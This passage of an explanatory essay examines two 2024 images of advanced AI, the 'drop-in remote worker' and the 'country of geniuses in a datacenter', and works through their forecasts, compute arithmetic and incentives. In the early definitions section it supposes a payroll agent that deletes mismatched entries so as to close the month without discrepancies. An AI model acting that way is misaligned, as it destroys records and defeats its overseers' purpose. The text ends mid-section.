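# "Drop-in remote worker" and "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as arguments about AI risk

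## The two images and where they came from

Two phrases from 2024, "drop-in remote worker" and "country of geniuses in a datacenter", describe AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the first in June for an AI system that a company could take on much like a new employee who works from home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, used the second in October for millions of fast copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. People have since used both phrases in arguments about jobs, national security and whether humans will stay in control of AI.

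### The basic terms

A payroll clerk who works from home reads emailed timesheets, enters the hours in the accounting software, rings a manager about a missing form and sends out the payments at the end of the month. She does all of this by computer and telephone, so software that could operate both might in principle do her job. A chatbot can explain to her how to work out overtime, but running the payroll would take an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between steps.

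Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, uses the term for technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner uses it for a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". That definition doesn't cover other jobs, such as payroll clerk, but Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles to automating them. A few lines earlier, however, he writes that AGI will be able to automate basically every job that people can do remotely. A system could meet the narrower definition and still fail at payroll, so it matters which definition an argument relies on.

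Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, whatever its intelligence relative to humans. The term might cover cheap, fairly unintelligent agents that took over most clerical work, but not a brilliant system that nobody deployed. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so it is defined by ability rather than effects.

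The remaining two terms, misalignment and loss of control, describe what can go wrong. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A small-scale example would be the firm's payroll agent deleting every entry that fails to match because it was told to close the month without discrepancies. The firm could still cancel the agent's password, restore the records and go back to the clerk. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape what happens.

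### Aschenbrenner and the remote worker

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021. At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which, according to Rose-Hulman's slides on *Situational Awareness* (2024), worked on getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company considered this a leak.

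On 4 June 2024 Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays. He says in the introduction that he used to work at OpenAI, but that the text is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip (Aschenbrenner 2024). His time at OpenAI therefore gives the forecast less authority than it might seem to. He offers no measurements from inside a lab, and readers can check most of his estimates against the same public data.

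The remote worker appears in the first chapter. Aschenbrenner extends two trends, in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, to the end of 2027. He then adds "unhobbling", his term for changes such as tools, memory and longer reasoning that release abilities a model already has. He compares GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever recruit five minutes into the job who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. Once models can absorb a company's context, work on long problems and use a computer, he expects "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, be onboarded, message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and finish on its own projects that would take a person weeks.

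He also wrote this as an investor. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him in late June 2024 as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. Using regulatory filings, the blogger kiankyars (2026) dates the first filing for the firm's main fund to 23 September 2024 and the first sale to investors to 1 November. The anchor investors were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe.

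The fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought into chip and memory makers, cloud providers and power companies that stood to gain if AI grew as Aschenbrenner predicted. Its reported return for 2026 through May was 270 per cent after fees, according to the Straits Times article *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* Then AI stocks fell. Banks demanded more collateral, and the sales Aschenbrenner made to meet their demands pushed prices down further, Fortune (2026) reported. At the end of July the fund sold most of its public holdings to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the fund's assets at more than $20 billion before the crisis and more than $10 billion in November 2026. An estimated $5 billion of what remains is a stake in Anthropic.

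So the forecast is also an investment thesis, and its author gains when other investors accept it. That is a reason to check his numbers carefully, but it is not evidence against them, and he presumably believes a prediction he has staked a fund on. Neither the 270 per cent nor the collapse is much evidence of whether the remote worker will arrive. Share prices depend on what investors expect chips and data centres to earn, and a fund that borrows heavily can fail over a few bad weeks in the market regardless of progress in AI.

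### Amodei and the country of geniuses

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was vice-president of research at OpenAI. He and his sister Daniela left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders feared OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely.

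Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits advanced AI could bring to health, neuroscience, poor countries, government and work in the five to ten years after it arrives. He calls this technology "powerful AI" and lists six properties, which cover its intelligence, its access to computers and equipment, its independence, and the number and speed of its copies. He then writes, "We could summarize this as a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'."

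One of Amodei's six properties of powerful AI closely resembles Aschenbrenner's remote worker. The AI carries out tasks that last hours, days or weeks on its own, "in the way a smart employee would", and asks questions when necessary. Each inhabitant of Amodei's country is thus an exceptionally talented remote worker. Aschenbrenner also describes a large population, with hundreds of millions of AGIs working on AI research in his second chapter. But "remote worker" brings to mind a single hire and a single employer, while "country" suggests a collective power that a government might have to contend with.

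Amodei's financial interest is larger than Aschenbrenner's and easier to see. Anthropic sells access to its models, and when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, he and his six co-founders together owned about 10 per cent of it. Their stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company has also disclosed commitments of about $895 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure. It will struggle to meet them unless customers pay for an enormous amount of work by AI.

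Amodei acknowledged this difficulty in 2024, when he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because he worried that an AI company that praises AI looks like a propagandist, or like a firm trying to distract people from the dangers. He has continued to speak publicly about both the benefits and the dangers. In his remarks at the listing, he spoke of a century of scientific and medical progress within a decade, named loss of control among the risks, and pledged to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems "will remain under human control".

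Aschenbrenner and Amodei also belong to the same small circle. Aschenbrenner opens his first chapter with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, relayed by Amodei. When he considers whether a shortage of training data will halt progress, he quotes Amodei's guess that it will not. He estimates that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had understood what was coming. The two forecasts therefore support each other less than they would if outsiders had reached them independently.

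### Why both authors wanted plainer words

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both distance themselves from science fiction, though for different reasons. Aschenbrenner is concerned with evidence. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and adds that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He also complains that people have watered down "AGI" until it means a very good chatbot. "Remote worker" is harder to water down because people can check whether the system finishes a three-week project.

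Amodei wants to avoid a science-fiction tone. In a footnote he calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and suggests "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. In the main text he says that the few people who discuss radical AI futures tend to bring in uploaded minds and space exploration. He doesn't argue that these are impossible, but he thinks the tone makes everyone else take the subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He would rather give a detailed picture and be wrong about most of the details than hedge everything.

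Familiar words help readers because most people know what a new colleague does in the first month and can judge whether a piece of software does the same. But "employee" also suggests, without any argument, somebody whom a manager can supervise and dismiss. Aschenbrenner's straight trend lines also call for caution, because they track only computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The step from a chatbot to a colleague depends largely on unhobbling, which he calls the hardest of his three factors to quantify. He concedes that unhobbling may fall short and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots".

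Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was using similar language in the same months. In "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, he imagined that each person would eventually have a "personal AI team" of virtual experts in different areas (quoted by the blogger manton in *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age*, 2024). He also wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. In "Reflections", published in January 2025, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, which NDTV covered in *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025). In a third post, "Three Observations", he returned to individuals, writing that within a decade everyone on Earth may be capable of accomplishing more than the most impactful person can today, a line that PC Gamer used as a headline.

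In Altman's posts of September 2024 and in "Three Observations", the AI multiplies what a person can do, and the person stays in charge. "Reflections" is closer to Aschenbrenner. It predicted that in 2025 agents may "materially change the output of companies". A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport checked that prediction against what had happened. The word "may" leaves Altman room to reply. This is a common difficulty with images of this kind, which describe the worker vividly but are unclear about what would count as its failure to arrive.

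### What AI can do and what it will do

These phrases all describe abilities, so an author who uses them to make a prediction must first say whether and when anyone will build such a system. Aschenbrenner does, though he calls his error bars large and admits that progress could stall. In his 2024 essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, then sets the question aside and assumes that it will arrive reasonably soon. The country of geniuses was his premise for discussing AI's benefits, so the essay is not proof that such a country is coming. Amodei was more definite by January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he believed it was a year or two away.

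A prediction about risk also has to cover what the system would do with its abilities. The clerk's job description shows that she can authorise payments, but even a more impressive description would not show whether she will pay herself twice. To judge that, her employer would look at references, audits and her conduct so far.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat alignment as a separate subject. Aschenbrenner gives it a chapter, where he describes reliable control of systems much smarter than people as an unsolved technical problem, but one he thinks researchers can solve. Amodei writes about a world in which everything goes right. When he lists the limits on what powerful AI could achieve, he notes that an aligned system would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The phrase "country of geniuses" fits either case. Anyone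 who argues from it to a catastrophe, or to the defeat of most diseases, has to add a premise about what the geniuses are trying to do.

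## How the remote-worker image is built

In his first chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates how much more computing, in effect, will go into training a leading AI model at the end of 2027 than went into GPT-4. He then argues about what sort of worker such a model could become. He bases the estimate largely on published measurements and the argument on comparisons with people, such as a schoolchild, a new employee or somebody with a week to think.

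### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. An OOM is a factor of ten, so a threefold increase is about half an OOM and a hundredfold increase is two. He counts OOMs of compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and of algorithmic efficiency, which improves when a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. Because OOMs are logarithms, increases that multiply can be added. If a lab uses ten times the compute and its methods are ten times as efficient, it gains one OOM from each, for a total of 2 OOMs, or a hundred times the "effective compute".

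He relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for his compute figures. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half. There is less evidence on algorithmic efficiency. The best data come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where the compute needed for a given score fell by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars, and the leading labs no longer publish their efficiency gains.

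The compute trend held up in the first year after Aschenbrenner wrote. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he projects that the largest training cluster will draw about 100 megawatts around 2024 and 1 gigawatt around 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) fits that projection, putting the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. For 2030, however, he expects about 100 gigawatts, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9. Much of that gap arises because his rough calculation holds the power needed for a given amount of computing constant, whereas chips' performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. Combining the paper's projected growth in power with that gain in efficiency gives growth in computing performance of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a little under his 0.5.

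### Why the total is about five

Aschenbrenner's best guess is that effective compute will grow by about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 100,000-fold, in the four years after GPT-4. But his yearly rates of 0.5 OOMs from compute and 0.5 from algorithms add up to 4 OOMs over four years, or 10,000-fold. He doesn't explain the difference, though his figures suggest where it comes from.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had finished training it in August 2022, and the later chapter starts its projection from August 2022. From then to the end of 2027 is about 5.3 years, so the "four years" are really more than five, at least for compute. At 1 OOM a year, that gives 5.3 OOMs. His separate estimates for compute and algorithms give nearly the same total. By the end of 2027, he thinks 2 further OOMs of compute are very likely and 3 are plausible. For algorithms he allows 1 to 3, with a best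 guess of 2. The low ends add up to 3 and the high ends to 6, which is the range he gives for the total. To reach 5, he has to add his best guess for algorithms to the compute figure he calls only plausible, so his best guess for the total leans optimistic.

The extra OOM matters because he promises another jump as big as the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4. He puts that jump at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so five would be enough to match it and four would not. Raw compute supplied 3.5 to 4 OOMs of the earlier jump, about half of it between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a data centre. The next jump would get only 2 or 3 OOMs from compute and the rest from better methods. The two jumps are equivalent only if better methods are as good as more compute at producing new abilities.

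Labs also need enough data to train on. Aschenbrenner notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps at first, but there is almost no further benefit after 16 passes. He concedes "a very real chance things stall out", though he expects labs to get round the problem by having models practise, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Kannegieter objects that most work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't produce a clear winner.

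Labs have since answered that objection for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), describes how they trained "reasoning" models on such problems. But in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for this kind of training. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that labs would need about a million times more of it to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. If Ord is roughly right, the steady progress up to GPT-4 is a poor guide to what this training will yield.

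Aschenbrenner's reply to readers who think 2027 is too early is that people should be unsure how many OOMs (orders of magnitude) AGI requires, and that the 2020s will cover about ten. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 a decade in its heyday. He expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars. On this view, AGI will probably come within five to ten years or else may take much longer.

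### Unhobbling

The 5 OOMs leave out unhobbling, the changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner compares a model without these changes to a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. She would do far better with scratch paper, and language models do far better when a prompt has them work step by step, a technique called chain of thought. He credits it with the equivalent of more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems. Training on human ratings of a model's answers increased usefulness even more. Raters liked a small model trained this way as much as a model over a hundred times larger without this training. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measured scores on its set of agent tasks of 5 per cent for the GPT-4 base model, 20 per cent for the version OpenAI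 released, and nearly 40 per cent for the same base model with further training and better tools and supporting software.

These gains are real, but a hundredfold gain measured by raters' preferences and a tenfold gain measured on maths are on different scales, so they can't be multiplied together and added to the 5 OOMs. Aschenbrenner says only that unhobbling is of "roughly similar magnitude" to the growth in compute.

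Calling a model hobbled also assumes that the ability is there and that something is holding it back. That was a fair description of chain of thought, because changing the prompt was enough to bring the ability out. It is harder to say in advance whether a model that loses track of a project on the third day is hobbled or can't do the work. Kannegieter thought the second more likely, arguing that giving a model a web browser won't teach it which pages to trust.

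### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner names three things that GPT-4 lacked and a remote worker would need. One is onboarding. A new hire becomes useful after about a month. Aschenbrenner suggests that a model could catch up by reading the company's documents and messages all at once, because the amount of text a model can process at one time had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it about as well as a person using the same materials.

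The worker also has to stick with a problem. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens before it went off course. Aschenbrenner treats each token as a word of a person's inner monologue, assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week, and converts a model's output into human working time:

| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human working time | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
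|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is correct. At 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour workweek comes to 240,000 tokens, which matches "hundreds of thousands". A million tokens is just over four workweeks, so "multiple months" takes two or three million.

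The weak point is the conversion rate of 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner says is a guess. The table also measures the length of the reasoning rather than its quality. A clerk who spends a week on a discrepancy in the accounts will usually have narrowed it down by Friday, but a model can write the equivalent 240,000 tokens and be no nearer the answer, or make a mistake early and build on it. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never catches an error, it will finish a hundred-step project without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Long reasoning is therefore useful only if the model can notice and correct its own errors. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this and thinks a small amount of further training might be enough. He notes that models hadn't already learned the skill because the internet contains almost no records of a person's complete reasoning over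 a month-long project.

He estimates the gain from longer thinking using a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more thinking time made up for 1 OOM less training. If office work behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking time would equal about 3 OOMs more training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so it is weak evidence about office work.

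Finally, the worker must use a computer as a person would, including for video calls. Aschenbrenner calls this the most straightforward of the three. Patel disagreed in June 2025, arguing that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes each training attempt slow and expensive, and that there is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text of the internet. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. His date is only about a year later than Aschenbrenner's.

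### The "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner thinks the last step in firms' adoption of AI could be abrupt, instead of each better model taking on a little more of the work. For example, an insurer might buy a system that can read claims but can't phone claimants or query a garage's estimate. The insurer would then have to redesign its forms, connect its databases and decide which employees will check the output. Aschenbrenner calls this tedious work "schlep". A system that could do the whole job would need none of it, because the insurer could give it an account and a manager, as it would a person. If such a system arrives before firms have finished adapting to the more limited tool, many will skip that tool, and the economic value of AI will jump. He compares this to a sonic boom. In the web edition of *Situational Awareness* he expects this effect, while in the PDF he writes only that it might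 happen.

Patel, who is more sceptical about dates, agrees that a complete worker would spread fast. In his December essay he argues that such an AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer could copy it without risking a bad hire. He concludes that when firms are slow to adopt today's models, it is mostly because the models lack abilities, rather than because the firms are cautious.

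The argument makes early sales hard to interpret. If most of the value arrives only once the worker is complete, partial tools would bring disappointing returns whether that was one year away or twenty. Aschenbrenner also needs the partial tools to sell well, because he expects companies to pay for larger clusters after seeing that revenue. He accepts that society or regulators may slow adoption in medicine and law, where ability alone does not qualify someone to practise.

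### School years are not a unit

Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He reasons that if 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute took models from preschool to high school, a similar increase should take them past people with doctorates. This assumes that the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-schooler equals the gap between a high-schooler and an expert. Nobody has shown that the two gaps are equal, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

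Kannegieter objected that GPT-4 was not comparable to a high-schooler. A teenager can drive a car or look after customers at a dealership, and can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could do none of this reliably, although it could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "highly imperfect" and cites better evidence in a footnote. OpenAI found that GPT-4's performance on coding problems followed a consistent trend across six orders of magnitude of compute. That is a good reason to expect higher scores on coding problems, but it doesn't establish what score would make a model equivalent to a colleague.

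The comparison with a child also misrepresents how the models improved. A preschooler becomes a high-schooler by learning and remains the same person, but after GPT-2, OpenAI trained a new and larger model, and then another.

Some of Kannegieter's other claims have not held up well. He wrote in August 2024 that large language models can't reason and so couldn't do AI research. A year later Patel, who doesn't favor early timelines, read the steps that newer models wrote out and found the models breaking problems down, reacting to their own ideas and correcting themselves. These written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the models have since done a good deal of the research work that Kannegieter had in mind.

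### One job or every job

Aschenbrenner defines AGI in two ways, as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job and as an AI that can do every remote job. These definitions matter more now that evidence is coming in about the first. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. By "leads" Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Both companies are describing their own products, but this is substantial progress towards the narrower definition, about a year before Aschenbrenner's date.

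Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers would make it possible to automate all other jobs, as Aschenbrenner expects. He says today's models lack a child's ability to learn from experience, and he doubts that a researcher without that ability will discover how to build it. He adds that the labs' spending suggests they doubt it too, because they pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and nobody would need those to automate AI research.

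An ordinary explanation for the spending is that customers will pay for Excel skills, and teaching a model those skills once is cheaper than having every copy learn them at every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but objects that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which no lab can teach in advance.

### Tasks and jobs

Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said AI would struggle with one part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Both were right. Her laboratory could have a macrophage classifier built for the way it prepares slides, but it would need another classifier for the next small task, and another when it changed its methods.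 Her employer pays her partly because she can learn new tasks and methods without a training project for each one.

A job in this sense includes noticing what needs doing, putting the tasks in order and dealing with the ones nobody listed. In his June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel says that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his interview transcripts for readability, but that he still hired a person to do it because the person got better at doing it the way he wanted. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel himself estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

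Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set the same standard in October 2025. He told Patel, in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and agents at the time couldn't yet do that work. Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has since narrowed the gap, because completing most of a research task from a general instruction is much more than classifying dots. But people still choose the tasks and check the results, and that work is also part of a job.

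### Learning on the job

Most of these objections stem from how models learn. Patel compares the way people must teach language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the instructions became, no student would learn this way. A model whose paragraphs are corrected will write better ones later in the same session, but it starts the next session without what it learned. Keeping notes helps only with what can be written down. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming agent, would undo a hard-won improvement after its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

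Aschenbrenner had seen the problem. In a footnote, he writes that a model can learn from a textbook placed in front of it about as well as a person can, but has no equivalent of the practice that turns such learning into lasting skill in people. He hoped that new training methods would supply one. His account of onboarding still relies on the model learning from material placed in front of it, and Patel's objection is strongest there. Reading a year of company messages may give a model the knowledge an employee has after a month, but not the skills she will have after a year.

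Two researchers replied below Patel's essay. Ryan Greenblatt argued that people also learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning, or training by reward, already does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he sees both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought that when models failed at programming, it was usually for other reasons, such as confusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected automated programmers to speed up research so much that learning on the job would follow quickly. He gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, while Patel said 2032. The four-year gap depends on whether AI can speed up AI research before it can learn on the job.

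Work on the problem has since increased. Inc. Russia describes a start-up called Trajectory, which retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's own workplace, under human supervision. Its founders compare an ordinary model to a brilliant graduate student in a first job, in an economy that values thirty years' experience. Researchers at Google have proposed giving models a "sleep" phase, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While awake, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During sleep it takes no new input and moves what it has learned into added parts of its network, so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite old. This overwriting is called catastrophic forgetting, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.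 He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, which gives him an incentive to be optimistic.

A more striking but more limited result came in November 2026, when researchers at six American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in the best result, the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody outside the team had yet repeated the experiment.

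This work weakens the claim that there is no obvious way to add lasting learning to current models, because several candidate methods now exist and at least one is on sale. Patel expected labs to release early versions in 2026 and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. An agent would answer his objection if it spent six months in one job and became clearly better at it than it was in the first week, without engineers retraining it for each new duty. An agent that completed a week-long project from a written brief would fit much of Aschenbrenner's description of the remote worker, but that would not show whether it could keep learning on the job.

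## How the country image is built and how its population is counted

In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei defines "intelligence" as a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, so he doesn't have to settle whether an AI can learn on the job. He then assumes a system that has more of this ability than any person and exists in millions of copies. He supports the number of copies only by referring to projected computing clusters, whereas Aschenbrenner published a calculation, and readers can check each of its inputs.

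### The six properties

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples of its skill include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. He also specifies that the AI can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, including to order materials or direct experiments. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

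Autonomy is the property that the country's models share with the remote worker, since both carry out long tasks alone. Amodei treats number and speed as a single property: the hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, and developers might train some groups further in a speciality.

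| | Country of geniuses | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Enough to complete a company's projects |
| Access to computers | Everything open to a person working virtually | Email, Slack, video calls and the company's software |
| Access to equipment | Robots and laboratory instruments, through a computer | None mentioned |
| Autonomy | Tasks lasting hours, days or weeks | Projects lasting weeks |
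| Number | Millions of copies | One hire; about 100 million human-equivalents once AI does AI research |
| Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed | No figure for the hire; about 5 times, later 100 times, for AI researchers |
| Coordination | Copies work alone or together, some with special training | Works with human colleagues; AI researchers also share context with one another |

The two images differ most in skill. Aschenbrenner thinks a remote worker would need a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, and "possibly not even that much better". Amodei defines the geniuses as more skilled than the most capable humans, even at ordinary computer work. If anything, the word "genius" understates this, since a Nobel laureate in chemistry is rarely also a first-rate novelist and programmer.

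An AI that ran a payroll well would therefore be weak evidence that the country of geniuses was close. That conclusion also needs an argument that progress will continue past the human level. Aschenbrenner points to AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), relies on a decade of steady improvement. He writes that if it continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, but that it is not certain to continue.

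### What more intelligence can buy

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour, land or capital its marginal return. In Amodei's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. He proposes thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster, and a project in which each experiment depends on the last has a minimum length. Second, data may be lacking. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than their accelerators can test. Third, some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing extends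 the forecast only a little. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth factor is the laws of physics, which are absolute.

Amodei uses these limits to reject the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the view that it would add very little, because over time intelligence can find ways around most of the limits. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the bigger accelerator sooner.

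Amodei's main example is biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

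The tenfold speed-up is small compared with the population he assumes. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 10 to 100 million geniuses. Aschenbrenner makes a similar estimate for AI research. He expects a million times more research effort to make it about ten times faster, partly because labs would still have limited computing power for experiments. If speed rose as a fixed power of effort, those figures would imply an exponent of one-sixth, and a workforce a hundred times smaller would still bring a speed-up of about 4.6 times. Neither author derives the tenfold figure this way, but the calculation suggests that the case for faster science can hold even if the headcount is far off.

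The limits slow some activities more than others. A new drug has to be tested on patients in a trial, while new software can be ready to test immediately. Amodei also accepts, in another footnote, that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI. He expects this to affect science less than people imagine, because the other limiting factors would remain. This suggests that smarter AIs would bring diminishing benefits, but it doesn't imply that the AIs would stay at the level he describes.

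### Aschenbrenner's footnote

Aschenbrenner works out his population in a footnote to his second chapter. He estimates how many tokens a future fleet of chips could produce in an hour, then divides by the number of tokens a person thinks in an hour. His calculation amounts to this formula:

N = G × c × p ÷ (60 × r)

N is the number of human-equivalents, and G is the number of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Renting one GPU for an hour costs c dollars, a dollar buys p tokens, and a person thinks r tokens a minute.

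Aschenbrenner assumes "10s of millions" of GPUs, each equivalent to an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 that rents for about $1 an hour. OpenAI was charging about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, which is taken as one GPU's hourly output. At that rate, 30 million GPUs produce 990 billion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so N, the equivalent number of people, is 165 million. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million and then halves it to leave half of the GPUs for experiments.

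The remaining 100 million measures an amount of work, so one copy running at five times human speed counts as five. They also work "day and night", which is 168 hours a week, so each works as many hours as about four people on a 40-hour week.

### What counts as a minute of thought

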